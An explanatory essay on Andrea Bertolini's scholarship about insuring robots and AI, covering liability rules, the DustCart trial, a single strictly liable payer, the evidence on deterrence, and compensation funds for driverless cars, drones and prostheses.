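# Andrea Bertolini on insurance, compensation funds and risk management for robots and AI

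## Why robots are hard to insure

Andrea Bertolini is an Italian scholar of private law who has written since 2013 on who should pay when a robot or an AI system causes harm. His profile at Scuola Superiore Sant'Anna, the Pisa university where he teaches, lists him as associate professor at its DIRPOLIS Institute and director of EURA, a centre on the regulation of robotics and AI. His University of Pisa profile lists him as a member of the research group behind RoboLaw, an EU-funded project that published guidelines on regulating robotics in 2014.

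Bertolini uses the word "robot" broadly. In the definition that EURA quotes from his 2013 article *Robots as Products*, a robot may have a body or be only software, and a person may control it, supervise it or leave it to act alone. A diagnostic program and a mechanical arm can therefore both be robots. His work covers the rules that decide who owes a victim money and the insurance or funds that pay it.

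### Who pays, and under which rule

Suppose a cleaning robot in a shop runs into a customer, who breaks a wrist. Under fault-based liability, the person who caused the harm pays only if they failed to take the care the law requires. The customer would have to prove that the shop did something wrong, such as skipping maintenance or running the robot at the busiest hour. *Management of Medico-Legal Risks in Digital Health Era* describes fault-based liability as the most common liability rule.

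Strict liability removes that burden. The customer must still prove the injury and its cause, but the responsible party pays whether or not it was at fault. Some defences may remain. Lawyers call the liability absolute when the law allows almost none.

Product liability makes manufacturers pay for harm caused by defective products. In the EU it rests on the Product Liability Directive of 1985, which a revised version replaced in 2024. The customer has to show that the robot was defective, meaning roughly that it was less safe than people are entitled to expect, but need not show that the manufacturer was careless. Courts have plenty of earlier cases to compare for a familiar product, but may have none for a new kind of robot. A judge decides only after the accident whether the design was safe enough, and a manufacturer that met every technical standard can still lose.

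Bertolini holds that robots are products, so these rules already apply to them. In a 2016 article, he and his colleagues called the supposed "legal gap" around robots a false problem, because every machine falls under some existing rule. But they doubted whether anyone could predict the result of applying those rules, and whether the result would be good.

### How an insurer arrives at a price

A company that sells or uses robots cannot know whether next year's accidents will cost it nothing or bankrupt it. Insurance replaces that uncertain loss with a known cost, the premium, which a manufacturer can spread across its customers by adding it to the price of each machine. First-party insurance covers the policyholder's own losses, and third-party insurance covers losses the policyholder causes to others. Both are usually optional, but the law requires third-party cover for some activities,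 such as driving.

To set a premium, an insurer needs two numbers: how often accidents happen and how much each one costs. Multiplied together, they give the expected loss:

*expected yearly loss per machine = accidents per machine per year × average cost of an accident*

Suppose, as an invented example, that 10,000 machines of a well-known type have 50 accidents a year, each costing €4,000. The total is €200,000, or €20 per machine. The insurer adds its running costs and a margin to set the price.

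In another invented example, the best available estimate for a new robot is between 1 and 100 accidents a year per 10,000 machines, costing between €2,000 and €200,000 each. The expected annual loss per machine is therefore between €0.20 and €2,000. An insurer that charges €20 a year may be collecting 100 times the expected loss or only a hundredth of it. If it charges €2,000 to protect itself, it will drive away most buyers of a cheap robot.

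*The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026) condenses the eight criteria of insurability associated with Berliner's 1982 work into six. The first is that losses occur by chance, and the second is "assessability of probability and severity". Losses from new robots can easily meet the first criterion but fail the second.

### Bertolini's diagnosis

Bertolini (2016), in *Insurance and Risk Management for Robotic Devices*, divided the obstacles to insuring robots into legal and material ones. On the legal side, it is uncertain which rules apply to robots, and several liability schemes overlap because people and machines increasingly act together, so it is unclear who is liable and on what conditions. On the material side, some devices are too new for anyone to have enough data on the kinds of damage they cause or how often they cause it. The joint article of the same year discussed the obstacles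 in more detail and listed three, splitting the material side into technical complexity and missing accident data.

A robot's surroundings complicate its risks as much as the machine itself does. Early industrial robots worked inside cages that kept people out of reach. A robot that works among the public meets conditions its designers did not choose, and the same malfunction can have very different results. A prosthetic leg that locks for a second may do far more harm on a staircase than in a living room. Bertolini and his co-authors thought that closer work between insurers and engineers would help but would not be enough.

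Missing data is a problem even for robots already on sale. In their survey of the market, the co-authors saw little difficulty with robot vacuum cleaners, which are small and weak and whose risks are easy to list. They saw more difficulty with surgical robots. The manufacturer of the da Vinci system, which a surgeon operates from a console, stated that insurance for minimally invasive surgery generally covered operations with its robot, but the co-authors could not establish whether the premiums took the robot into account. Italian law already required insurance for drones, yet insurers had too little data to write contracts suited to drones.

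Bertolini and his co-authors accepted that driverless cars would make accidents from inattention and recklessness negligible. They doubted that insurance would therefore get cheaper, because new weaknesses would appear, such as remote attacks on a car's software. Insurers' long records of human driving are of little use in estimating these new risks. One such attack could also damage many cars on the same day, leaving insurers with many claims at once.

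The third obstacle is uncertainty over who is liable. If a person shares control of a car with its software, a court has to separate the driver's mistake from the producer's, and it can do so only if someone can reconstruct what happened. If a robot learns, the victim may blame the producer for leaving out safeguards, and the producer may blame the user who "taught" the machine something nobody could have predicted. An Italian court might also apply the rules on harm caused by animals or by things in a person's custody, although their drafters did not have robots in mind. Without knowing who will have to pay for the harm, nobody can tell who should buy the insurance.

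Later writing on surgery supports this. *Medical liability in paediatric robotic surgery* treats distinguishing human error from device malfunction as a central challenge for courts, and it spreads potential responsibility across the surgeon, the assistants, the nurses and the hospital. These problems already arise with robots that do not yet act autonomously. The German insurance group ERGO (2026) sees the same trend in autonomous vehicles, contrasting today's questions about them with the relative clarity of earlier cases, in which an employee misused a machine or a driver caused a crash.

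The joint article also widened the list of harms an insurer might have to price. "Hard" damages are physical, as when a robot strikes someone or breaks something. "Soft" damages are psychological, and may affect a person's thinking, social life or emotions after long contact with a machine, such as a personal care robot. The co-authors took an example from the psychologist Sherry Turkle, who described "nurturing machines" that give their users a compulsion to look after them, and compared the danger to gambling machine addiction. They offered only analogies here, with no counts of actual cases. The distinction still matters for pricing, because soft damage has no obvious date and no repair bill, which makes both numbers in the insurer's calculation harder to estimate.

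### The DustCart trial

The best concrete case in Bertolini's early work is DustCart, a rubbish-collecting robot about the size of a person. It came out of DustBot, an EU-funded project that Sant'Anna coordinated. A resident telephoned for it, and it drove itself to the door, took a bag of rubbish and carried it to a collection site. From 15 June to 7 August 2010 it served 24 families and 10 businesses in Peccioli, a small medieval town in Tuscany. Salvini, Teti and colleagues (2011), who took part in the trial, counted 35 users and reported that the robot shared the streets with pedestrians, bicycles and cars without causing problems. The town had set aside a lane for it and put up warning signs.

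Insuring DustCart took some negotiation. Ordinary compulsory motor insurance did not fit because the robot had no human driver. Sant'Anna's BioRobotics Institute already had a general policy covering its research, including demonstrations of prototypes anywhere in the world, but running a robot on an open street seemed to be a new kind of risk. The institute therefore bought an extension from its usual insurer for about €800. The extension did not cover damage to the robots themselves, which the team's broker described as the hardest risk to insure on acceptable terms.

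Paolo Dario, who coordinated DustBot, said in *Europe's first mobile robotic bin-on-call* (2010), published during the trial, that having insurance "basically means that the insurer is satisfied that the robot is safe". Bertolini and his co-authors, however, wrote that the extra premium in this kind of arrangement was not based on any exact calculation of foreseeable risks from existing data. They considered such a contract potentially hazardous for both sides, tolerable for an exceptional test but "absolutely inadequate" for selling the robot to the general public.

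Their reading is better. An insurer can guess when it covers a supervised eight-week trial for a long-standing client, because even a bad guess costs it little. Dario estimated the European market at 100,000 robots or more. A mistake of €100 per robot, trivial in Peccioli, would add up to at least €10 million across that market.

The trial also did little to replace the guess with knowledge. DustCart ran for 454 hours, covered 114.6 kilometres and had no accidents. A common statistical rule of thumb for a record with no accidents is that the highest rate consistent with it, at 95% confidence, is three divided by the time observed. For DustCart that is about one accident every 150 hours, so the Peccioli record is consistent with anything from no accidents to about thirteen a year for a robot working 2,000 hours annually. By the same rule, a manufacturer would need about 300 machine-years without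 an accident to show that a robot has fewer than 100 accidents a year per 10,000 machines, the top of the invented range above.

### What follows for the market, and the first remedy

Bertolini and his co-authors expected insurers to refuse to cover some robots, apply existing contracts that fit badly, or charge higher premiums. Each response would slow the spread of robots and weaken the industry that makes them. The co-authors called this a technology-chilling effect, in which society loses a useful technology, or gets it late, because its legal costs are too high or too uncertain.

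*A Critical Look at Smart Wheelchairs* (2018) gives an example. The usual protection against a malfunctioning robot is an emergency stop button, which many people with severe physical disabilities cannot reliably press. If a wheelchair steers itself into an obstacle and injures its user, the manufacturer faces a claim whose size is hard to predict because there is little precedent. The paper calls that exposure "unbounded" and a significant disincentive to invest. The people who lose most are those the product would have helped, as Bertolini had already said of robotic prostheses.

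Insurers have not generally refused to cover robots. According to Business Insurance's *Robotics exposures reboot risk*, the American insurer AIG has offered cover to businesses that make or operate robots since 2016, the year of Bertolini's two articles. But it sells professional, general and product liability cover as separate policies, so the buyer has to work out which one applies to a given accident.

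The shortage of data lasted longer. *Reinsurance News* (2018), a publication for actuaries, described insurers facing new technologies with "little or no historical risk data". A later revision of *Algorithmic Insurance* (2021) cites a 2023 report by Zurich Insurance Group, which found that both AI developers and insurers lacked the tools to assess liability for algorithms accurately. Bertolini's diagnosis therefore still held seven years later, for software as well as robots.

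The shortage also perpetuates itself. Without insurance, few companies will put robots on the street, so insurers lack the accident records they need to set prices. The first remedy in both 2016 articles was to break this cycle by testing robots in real settings. The joint article suggested doing so in deregulation areas, where the authorities relax the ordinary rules for trials, and in robotics innovation facilities, where developers can try out their machines. According to the joint article, a new legal duty to buy insurance would not solve the problem and might make it worse.

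They admitted that testing has limits. Developers can test a rubbish-collecting robot on the few mapped streets where it will work. But a prosthesis or an exoskeleton goes wherever its wearer goes, so only widespread use, with the accidents that come with it, would produce reliable figures. That makes the first users experimental subjects, so the co-authors wanted approval from ethics committees, informed consent and compliance with the rules on clinical trials. They also cited the Collingridge dilemma, from *The Social Control of Technology*: the effects of a technology are hard to predict until it is in wide use, and by then it is hard to change.

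Even widely used robots yield imperfect data. Surgical robots have been in hospitals for many years, and *Medicolegal aspects of robotic-assisted surgery* compares two records of what went wrong. In MAUDE, the US database of reports on medical devices, malfunctions of the device or its instruments make up 75.9% of adverse event reports, though such events are heavily underreported. Most lawsuits, however, allege negligent surgery, misdiagnosis or a failure to obtain proper consent. An insurer that priced a manufacturer's policy from MAUDE and a hospital's from lawsuits would get very different estimates of the risks in the same operating theatre.

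Testing helps least with the third obstacle, uncertainty about who is liable. An insurer can learn from a million accident-free hours how rarely a robot hurts anyone, but not whom a court would order to pay when it does. Bertolini and his co-authors asked lawyers to work out how courts would probably decide under existing law for each device, and then to propose better rules where the answer was unclear or undesirable. His own proposal, the risk management approach, starts from the task of proposing better rules.

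## The risk management approach: naming one party who pays first

Bertolini gave the fullest account of this approach in *Artificial Intelligence and Civil Liability* (2020), a non-binding study for the European Parliament's Committee on Legal Affairs. Under his rule, liability falls on the party best placed to identify a risk, control and minimise it, and manage its cost. A party manages cost well if it can spread the cost of accidents over many people, for example by buying insurance or charging every customer slightly more.

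The law names one party in advance for each kind of technology, and every victim claims against it. Bertolini calls this party the single entry point, or one-stop shop. Its liability is strict, or even absolute. Once it has paid, it has a right of recourse, meaning it can recover money from others who contributed to the harm.

### The argument step by step

Lawyers usually expect liability both to discourage carelessness before an accident and to compensate the victim afterwards. Bertolini thinks it often does little to discourage carelessness. He considers market pressure and safety regulation more effective than the threat of a lawsuit. A company that sells dangerous machines loses customers, and safety rules can specify in detail what it must do before it sells anything.

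He therefore makes compensation the main purpose of liability. In his view, a victim deserves at least partial compensation unless she alone caused the accident. When victims are not compensated, the people who profit from a technology or enjoy using it shift part of its cost onto others, which distorts competition.

Complex technology makes this more likely. Bertolini imagines a partly automated car that hits a pedestrian on a zebra crossing. The pedestrian might have a claim against the owner, the driver, the producer, the internet provider, the company that runs the "smart" road or a firm that rents out the car. The cause might be a software error, a lost connection or the driver's decision to switch on the automation. Lawyers call it alternative causation when it is unclear which of several parties caused the harm. If the pedestrian sues one party, the judge may blame another. Suing all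 of them costs more. Many victims would give up or sue the weakest party, such as the car's owner.

Naming one payer spares the victim this choice, provided the law defines the payer narrowly. If a statute used a broad term that covered all six parties, the pedestrian would have to guess again. All six might also have to insure against the same accident, which would raise the price of the service.

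An invented example shows what is at stake. A victim has lost €8,000, has a 50% chance of winning in court and would spend €6,000 on lawyers and technical experts. Each side bears its own costs, so her expected result is:

*0.5 × €8,000 − €6,000 = −€2,000*

Someone with an €8,000 loss, €6,000 in legal costs and an even chance of winning would not sue, because she would lose €2,000 on average. She would need a better than 75% chance of winning to make suing worthwhile. In much of Europe the loser pays both sides' costs, but that would not help her. If the defendant also spends €6,000, she gains €8,000 half the time and loses €12,000 half the time, which still averages a loss of €2,000. If her original loss were €80,000, with the same costs and odds, she would sue. This fits Bertolini's observation that European product liability cases cluster around serious harm, simple products and business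 claimants.

Now suppose the law names the producer as the single entry point. Recovery is almost certain and claiming costs €1,000, so the victim nets about €7,000. If 1,000 people a year make such claims, the producer pays €8 million, or €20 for each of the 400,000 units in use. If a sensor supplier caused a quarter of the accidents, the producer can recover €2 million from the supplier, which reduces its own cost to €15 per unit. The supplier, which can fix the sensor, then bears the cost of the sensor's faults, and the victim does not have to wait for the two companies to settle.

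Spreading accident costs through prices works best for large producers. A producer with 400 units and the same accident rate would expect one claim a year, still €20 per unit on average. But it would have about an 8% chance of three or more claims, which would cost it at least €60 per unit. It would need insurance to spread that risk, while a large producer can do so through prices alone.

### The comparison with consumer sales

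Bertolini's model is the Consumer Sales and Guarantees Directive, the EU law on faulty goods in force when he wrote. A buyer could demand repair, replacement or money back from the seller, without having to find out who in the supply chain had made the mistake. The seller could then claim against the manufacturer, with which it already did business.

This precedent shows that the law can name one payer and leave businesses to divide the cost among themselves, but it gives weaker support to the rest of the approach. As Bertolini acknowledges, most sellers have no direct control over the quality of what they sell, so a seller would fail his test of control. The law makes the seller liable because the buyer knows where to find it. The sums also differ greatly, since replacing a faulty toaster costs about the price of a toaster, while compensating someone injured by a robot can cost many times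 the robot's price.

### Does liability make products safer?

Bertolini bases his doubts about deterrence partly on a study of small aircraft in the United States. American manufacturers had faced lawsuits over planes they had built decades earlier. In 1994 Congress ended their liability for accidents involving aircraft with fewer than 20 seats once the aircraft were 18 years old. Helland and Tabarrok (2008), in *Product Liability and Moral Hazard*, used this age limit as a natural experiment. A plane's design does not change when it reaches 18 years, but its owner can no longer sue the manufacturer. If accidents suddenly become rarer at that age, the likely reason is that owners and pilots are behaving differently.

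The two economists followed a sample of 20,000 aircraft from 1982 to 2003. They compared planes over and under 18 years old, before and after the new law, and adjusted for age, model and year of manufacture. As a check, they repeated the analysis as if Congress had passed the law in 1987, and found no effect. In *Aviation, Liability Law, and Moral Hazard* (Marginal Revolution, 2013), his summary of the final version, Tabarrok reports that the probability of an accident fell by about 13.6%. Owners retired older planes and flew less at night, and pilots wore seat belts and filed flight plans more often.

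Bertolini wrote that studies of aviation appear to confirm that liability is a poor deterrent. This study cannot show that this is true for manufacturers, because they had finished their safety work on the planes years before the law changed. It shows that owners and pilots took more care once they had to bear more of the loss, which suggests that liability rules shape behaviour.

Helland and Tabarrok explain the result with a standard economic model. If *L* is the loss from an accident and *s* is the share of it that the manufacturer bears, then:

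*manufacturer's gain from a precaution = s × L × reduction in the chance of an accident*

*user's gain from a precaution = (1 − s) × L × reduction in the chance of an accident*

No division of a loss between manufacturer and user gives both the full incentive to prevent it. Suppose a precaution reduces the chance of an €8,000 loss by one percentage point, which saves €80 on average. A manufacturer that bears the whole loss will spend up to €80 on the precaution, and a fully compensated user will spend nothing. If they share the loss equally, each will spend up to €40, so neither will take the precaution if it costs €60.

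With a single entry point, the party that pays for everything has every reason to be careful, while the others have less. Users keep some reason to protect themselves because money rarely makes up for an injury, but the law may need to hold them to certain duties. Bertolini describes a 2018 British law under which the owner of an automated vehicle can lose compensation for an accident caused by failing to install a safety-critical software update. Helland and Tabarrok warn against generalising from aviation, which is heavily regulated and whose customers have plenty of safety information. Pilots also have far more control over an accident than a pedestrian whom a delivery robot knocks over.

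*The Uneasy Case for Product Liability* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2010) gives Bertolini better support. It reviews what happened to safety as American product liability lawsuits multiplied. Aircraft manufacturers' liability costs rose from $24 million in 1976 to $210 million in 1986, yet the rate of fatal accidents fell more slowly than it had in earlier decades. A statistical study of motor vehicle deaths from 1950 to 1988 found that liability had essentially no effect. Lawsuits over the vaccine against diphtheria, pertussis and tetanus rose from an average of two a year to 217, but the vaccine stayed the same. Polinsky and Shavell concluded that liability often adds little to the safety that reputation and regulation already provide, at least for products that sell widely.

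They accept that this literature is small and open to criticism. It covers few industries, where reputation and regulation may be unusually strong. Case studies of car defects also suggested that lawsuits sometimes sped up improvements that other pressures would eventually have produced.

Their argument is weaker for many robots. They expect liability to do more good when a product does not sell widely, because buyers and regulators are then less likely to notice its problems. Most new robots do not sell widely at first. They also see a stronger case for liability when the victim is not a customer. A pizza parlour loses business if its pizzas poison people, but probably not if its delivery vans hit pedestrians. Similarly, a drone that falls on a passer-by injures someone who is not a customer.

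Polinsky and Shavell would consider curtailing product liability, because many victims already have insurance and each dollar victims receive through the courts costs more than a dollar in legal expenses. Bertolini, by contrast, wants stricter liability because he puts compensation first and expects claims against a single payer to be cheap. His case therefore depends on how much having a single payer saves in legal costs, and he argues for that saving mainly by analogy with consumer sales law.

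The aircraft industry also shows the limits of spreading costs through prices. A manufacturer cannot raise the price of a plane it sold 30 years ago. By 1994, according to Marginal Revolution, lawsuits had driven the makers of small planes "into the ground". Higher prices can also make people less safe. Nelson and Drews (2008), in *Strict Product Liability and Safety*, estimated that rising liability costs cut sales of new small aircraft by 90%. This made the fleet older, which raised the accident rate by 25% to 35% between 1981 and 2000. Similarly, a large liability charge on a safe automated car could keep people driving old cars that are more dangerous.

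Bertolini's approach depends on liability having some effect on safety. If it had none, there would be little reason to ask who controls a risk, and the law could name any solvent company with good insurance. He claims only that liability is "not always" effective, and he sometimes relies on its effects himself. For example, he wants the party who pays for accidents with automated cars to be one that can reduce risks and keep the software up to date.

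### One class of technology at a time

The party best placed to handle a risk differs from one technology to another, so Bertolini rejects a single liability rule for all AI. In what he calls a class-by-class approach, he first chooses a group of applications with similar technology and similar legal and social problems. He then examines the national and EU law that already applies to them, to see what incentives it creates and whether victims go uncompensated. He proposes a new rule only if that law falls short, and the new rule makes one party strictly liable.

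Two technologies do not belong in one class just because they are similarly dangerous. Drones and driverless cars both move through public space and can injure strangers, but most drones have an operator, whereas most cars belong to private owners. In a hospital, "operator" might mean the doctor, whom Bertolini wants to protect. He adds that lawmakers have always treated road accidents and medical malpractice separately, and he sees no reason to merge them merely because both now involve AI.

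The method requires someone to decide where each class ends. A wheeled robot that delivers parcels along the pavement shares features with both a car and a drone. Until lawmakers assign it to a class, people it harms can rely only on the general rules. Bertolini suggests that an agency or a group of experts could watch for technologies that need attention. But he objects to relying on a reform of the Product Liability Directive partly because it would take too long, and passing a series of separate laws could take just as long.

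### Who should pay in four cases

Bertolini found that existing law worked well for the industrial robots he examined, which were robots that work beside people, robots that move around a factory and exoskeletons that workers wear. He recommended no new liability law for them. An injured worker can obtain compensation through social insurance or from the employer, whether or not the robot was defective or a colleague was careless. The employer chooses the machines and organises the work, so it can also prevent accidents. The employer can then claim against the manufacturer or the firm that installed the robot, or negotiate a better contract. These businesses have comparable expertise, so the difficulties that defeat ordinary claimants matter less.

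He treated automated vehicles differently, focusing on cars in which a person may still have to take over. When such a car causes an accident, traffic law can make the driver or owner liable, while product liability law can make the producer liable. Recording what the car did helps, but most victims cannot afford to have the data interpreted. Germany and the UK had already passed their own laws, and he expected other countries to do the same, which would fragment the market. He therefore recommended an EU law that makes either the producer or the owner strictly liable. He did not say which, but noted that the choice could influence which kind of car prevails. A producer that has to pay for every accident has a reason to remove the human driver, since it would otherwise be paying for the driver's mistakes.

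With diagnostic systems, Bertolini worried mainly about doctors. A patient may sue a doctor for following a program's wrong advice or for rejecting advice that was right. The producer is harder to hold liable, because if it discloses that its program is right 95% of the time, a mistake within the other 5% probably does not make the program defective. The producer can also argue that the doctor made the final decision. Bertolini feared that doctors would protect themselves by ordering unnecessary tests or by following the program against their own judgement. He would shield them from liability and make the hospital, the producer or the provider of the system strictly and absolutely liable. For surgical robots that act autonomously, he thought the producer would most likely be the best party to hold liable.

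For drones, he chose the operator, which EU safety rules already made responsible for flying safely and which can buy insurance. Most member states already had some form of strict liability for drones, so he considered a common EU rule useful but not urgent. For private flying, where the owner may be easier to identify than the person at the controls, he would hold the owner liable, either alone or together with the operator. Joint liability departs from the idea of a single payer, but it gives the victim a second source of compensation.

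### Can a legislator know in advance who is best placed?

These results are only partly encouraging. Bertolini could name a payer for industrial robots and most drones, where existing law had largely settled the question. He left the choice open for automated vehicles and diagnostic systems, the two cases where he thought existing law was inadequate.

Bertolini argues that without accident data, nobody can reliably sort new devices into high-risk and low-risk groups. The lack of data also makes it hard to say who controls a risk best. For example, a legislator can't tell whether the producer or the owner could prevent more automated car crashes without knowing whether the crashes come mainly from bad software or bad maintenance. Still, choosing who pays first requires less information than setting a premium. Even without accident records, a legislator can find out who writes the software,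 who can change it and who sells enough units to spread the cost.

The tests can also point to different parties. A hospital decides how its doctors use a diagnostic program, but only the producer can correct it, and the producer may be a small start-up that could not pay a large claim. Bertolini gives no rule for weighing one test against another.

Naming the wrong party to pay first does less damage when that party can pass the cost on. A factory owner can sue a robot supplier or demand a lower price next time. A private owner can do neither in practice, and Bertolini concedes that proving a defect in a drone may be difficult even for a party seeking recourse. Suppose a drone's owner has paid a passer-by €8,000 and has a 50% chance of recovering it from the producer at a cost of €6,000. The owner will not try, because the expected recovery is only €4,000. The victim in the earlier example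 did not sue for the same reason. Where there is a choice, this is a strong argument for naming a producer, a hospital or an employer instead of a private person.

The payer also needs enough money. Economists call a party judgment-proof if it cannot pay what a court orders. Imagine a drone company with €50,000 in assets and a 1% chance each year of causing €1 million in harm. The expected harm is €10,000 a year, but the company can lose only its €50,000, so its own expected loss is €500. It would refuse to spend €2,000 on a precaution that removed the danger, and after an accident the victim would recover at most 5% of the loss. Strict liability does not solve this problem, so for some technologies Bertolini combines it with insurance or a compensation fund.

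## When to require insurance and when to use a compensation fund

The usual remedy when a liable party has too little money is to require insurance. If the drone company with €50,000 in assets had to hold €1 million of cover before flying, its victim could collect the full €1 million. Bertolini supports this remedy only under certain conditions. In his 2020 study he recommends it when accident statistics let insurers assess the risk. He expects that insurers may offer no suitable policy when few people use the technology, or when several parties might be liable and the law does not clearly make one of them responsible. Compulsory insurance would then amount to a ban on using the robot. A general duty to insure could therefore strongly discourage new technology.

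For some of these cases he suggests considering a no-fault compensation fund, typically combined with liability caps, though he does not claim that a fund is always better. The money could come from a special tax or fee on producers, service providers or users, or from public spending. A special tax or fee keeps the cost among people who profit from the technology or enjoy using it, which is one of his general aims for liability. Public spending also charges people who do neither, so it needs a separate justification.

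A cap on liability limits the largest possible claim, which can make a risk insurable. Treaties already cap liability for nuclear accidents and for damage that aircraft cause on the ground. Bertolini wants each cap to be proportionate to the risks of one class of application. A single cap for all AI would have to fit both a robotic hand and a driverless bus. A cap of €20 million might suit a bus that can injure 30 people at once, but it would not help the maker of the hand. Lowering it to €200,000 would help the maker, but 30 injured passengers would then get less than €7,000 each. Bertolini sees no need for a cap for drones, because he does not expect their accidents to be catastrophic.

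### Why the number of users matters

In *RoboLaw* (2014), an article for the robotics website Robohub, Bertolini wrote that compulsory third-party insurance might be sufficient for driverless cars because so many people would use them. He did not think it would necessarily work for prostheses or robot companions. A hypothetical €1 million claim would cost each user €2,000 if 500 users shared it, but only €2 if 500,000 did.

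The larger market will also have more accidents, so its users do not necessarily pay less on average. Suppose each user has a 1 in 5,000 chance per year of causing a €1 million loss. The expected annual cost is then €200 per user in both markets. A market of 500,000 users will have about 100 such accidents a year, usually between 80 and 120, which keeps the cost between €160 and €240 per user. A market of 500 users will have no claims in about nine years out of ten, but a single claim uses up ten years of everyone's €200 premiums.

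A big insurer could absorb that one claim among its other business. It would still need to know the accident rate, and 500 users produce only about one claim in ten years, compared with about 1,000 from 500,000 users. It would also have to pay engineers and lawyers to study the device. A €500,000 study would add €1 per user in the large market and €1,000 in the small one. A small market can therefore remain uninsured even if the device is safe.

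### Driverless cars

EU law requires car owners to buy third-party insurance and lets victims claim directly from the insurer. Each member state must also have a fund for victims of uninsured or unidentified vehicles. Bertolini's early proposals for driverless cars built on this system. He made them in a paper with Erica Palmerini, the scientific coordinator of RoboLaw, in the collection *Upcoming Issues of EU Law* (Heusel, Ballesteros and colleagues, 2014).

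One proposal would have the owner's insurer pay the victim. The other would let victims claim from their own insurer or from a fund by proving only that a driverless car was involved in the accident. The paper noted that, under the first proposal, if the owner's insurer can recover its money from the producer, the producer still faces the lawsuits that discourage it from building the car. Bertolini therefore suggested exempting producers from liability if their cars met detailed standards set by an independent technical body. In his 2020 study, he instead proposed that whoever pays the victim should keep a right of recourse.

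Bertolini thought an owner's duty to insure would eventually lose its justification. In *On Robots and Insurance* (2016), he, Morachioli, Trieste and colleagues argued that existing insurance might be adequate as long as a person supervises an automated car. Once no human can intervene, only the producer or designer is responsible for how the car drives, and making the owner pay for insurance may be "plainly unjustified". They saw no efficiency argument for it either, since an owner is neither richer than a car company nor better able to spread costs.

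This argument is stronger on control than on fairness. Bertolini expects a liable producer to add its insurance costs to the price of the car, so the owner pays either way. But a producer that insures its whole fleet learns about every accident and can correct the software in every car, while an owner can do neither. When cars no longer have human drivers, it would be better to move the duty to insure to the producer than to end it, because without insurance victims could go uncompensated if a producer went bankrupt.

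A duty to insure does not decide who is liable. In a 2020 study, Bertolini calls such duties insufficient for partly automated cars while it remains unclear which party bears which risk. The British law of 2018 deals with this by requiring a policy that covers failures of the driving technology and protects both the owner and third parties. The insurer pays first and can then seek to recover the money from whoever is liable. Better accident records would not meet Bertolini's conditions without a rule of this kind.

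### Drones

Morachioli and colleagues used drones as their example when they warned against new duties to insure. Rules from Italy's civil aviation authority, in force since 30 April 2014, forbid flying a remotely piloted drone without third-party insurance that provides at least the minimum cover EU law sets for aircraft. Morachioli and colleagues found it unclear what contracts insurers were actually offering, given the lack of data.

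The EU rules base the minimum cover on an aircraft's weight. For an aircraft under 500 kg, it is 750,000 Special Drawing Rights (an international unit of account), or about €900,000 at 2020 exchange rates. Bertolini objects that weight is a poor guide to danger. A light drone over a crowd can do more harm than a heavier one over a field, and an experienced operator is less likely to crash. He would make the cover, the premium and even the duty to insure depend on the area below the flight and the operator's experience. Toy drones and model aircraft could be exempt.

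Under the EU rule, drone operators must buy insurance, but insurers need not sell it to them. Bertolini notes that compulsory motor insurance also obliges insurers to provide cover. An insurer that cannot price a drone's risk can refuse to cover it, and an operator without cover cannot legally fly. Requiring insurers to sell would not solve the problem if they could still charge any price.

In his 2020 study, however, Bertolini considered the existing rules for drones adequate in most cases and treated compulsory insurance as an extra protection for victims. This judgement is milder than the 2016 warning, and his drone case study gives no accident or premium figures to explain the change. Alongside the insurance, he now wanted a fund that would pay when a drone was uninsured or could not be identified after a crash, when the insurer was insolvent, or when the policy excluded an unauthorised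 flight. Insurers would finance the fund with part of their premiums, as they do for road accidents.

This fund has a much easier task than one that replaces insurance. It pays only for the cases that insurance misses, so a wrong estimate costs it less. But it depends on the insurance market for its income, so it could not work for a class of robots that no insurer will cover.

### Robotic prostheses

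A robotic prosthesis translates signals from its wearer's body into movement. If a robotic hand fails, the wearer may drop a cup or lose control of a car. In a paper in the collection by Heusel and colleagues, Bertolini refers to Christian Kandlbauer, an Austrian with two prosthetic arms who was allowed to drive a specially adapted car and died after a road accident in 2010. Bertolini uses the case to show how hard it would be to find out whether a prosthesis caused the accident, and does not claim that one did.

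Product liability would make the producer pay for the consequences of any defect, whatever the wearer was doing at the time. These costs could be very high and are hard to predict, and Bertolini expected insurance to be hard to obtain because so few people use these devices. Together with high research costs, these problems could deter a company from ever developing the device.

Bertolini also uses disability rights to argue for rules that favour robotic prostheses. The EU ratified the UN Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities in 2010. Article 4 commits the convention's parties to promote the development and availability of new assistive technologies, with priority for affordable ones. Bertolini reads this as a possible duty to adopt favourable rules for robotic prostheses, including a special liability regime. He argues that the convention at least makes such rules reasonable.

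The convention better supports the second, weaker claim. A government could also promote prostheses by funding research or buying the devices for patients, without changing who is liable. When a faulty prosthesis injures someone, it is often the wearer. Making prostheses cheaper by leaving injured wearers without compensation would fit poorly with the aim of protecting people with disabilities, so the case for limiting producers' liability depends on a fund that pays adequate compensation.

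Bertolini proposed a no-fault fund that would work as follows:

- An independent technical body sets detailed safety standards, and the producer has its device certified.
- The fund covers every accident involving the use of a prosthesis, unless someone caused it intentionally or its cause had nothing to do with the device.
- The victim does not have to prove a malfunction, and the user cannot sue the producer of a certified device.
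- Producers pay a tax or a percentage of the device's price into the fund, and governments may add public money.

Bertolini preferred a no-fault fund to first-party insurance because the market was small and he wanted to favour the wearer. Public money matters more to such a fund than the term "no-fault" suggests. If 500 users each paid €200 a year, the fund would collect €100,000 a year, a tenth of a single €1 million claim. Without a subsidy or a large reserve, it would face the same problem as an insurer in a small market.

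The fund might also have to pay more claims than a liable producer would. A wearer who drops a pan may be unable to tell whether the hand failed or she misjudged her grip. Under product liability she would have to prove a defect, while the fund would probably pay in both cases. Paying in both cases saves the cost of an investigation but raises the levy. If the levy is based on price, the maker of an expensive, safe hand pays more than the maker of a cheap, dangerous one.

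### Electronic personhood as a way to pool assets

Some AI services have so many contributors that the law may struggle to choose which one should pay first. For these, Bertolini considers "electronic personhood", by which he means a legal entity, like a company, that holds the contributors' money and is liable for the harm their system causes. He rejects the idea of a machine with rights because he regards existing AI systems only as products.

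Suppose three firms supply the software, the data and the computing for a financial advice service, and hold 50%, 30% and 20% of such an entity. A customer who wins €100,000 in damages claims the money from the entity, which pays from its own assets or insurance. The firms in effect bear €50,000, €30,000 and €20,000. If faulty data caused the loss, the entity can pay the data supplier a smaller share of the profits. A public register would show who has a stake in the service.

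Bertolini's 2014 paper applied the idea to personal care robots. A robot would start with some capital and earn fees for its work. Part of the fees would go to its owner as a dividend, and the rest could pay for damage. The paper conceded that insurance could achieve some of the same results. By 2020 he thought the idea suited AI services, such as consultancy or financial trading, better than products. He ruled it out for driverless cars and preferred other legal tools for most, if not all, existing applications.

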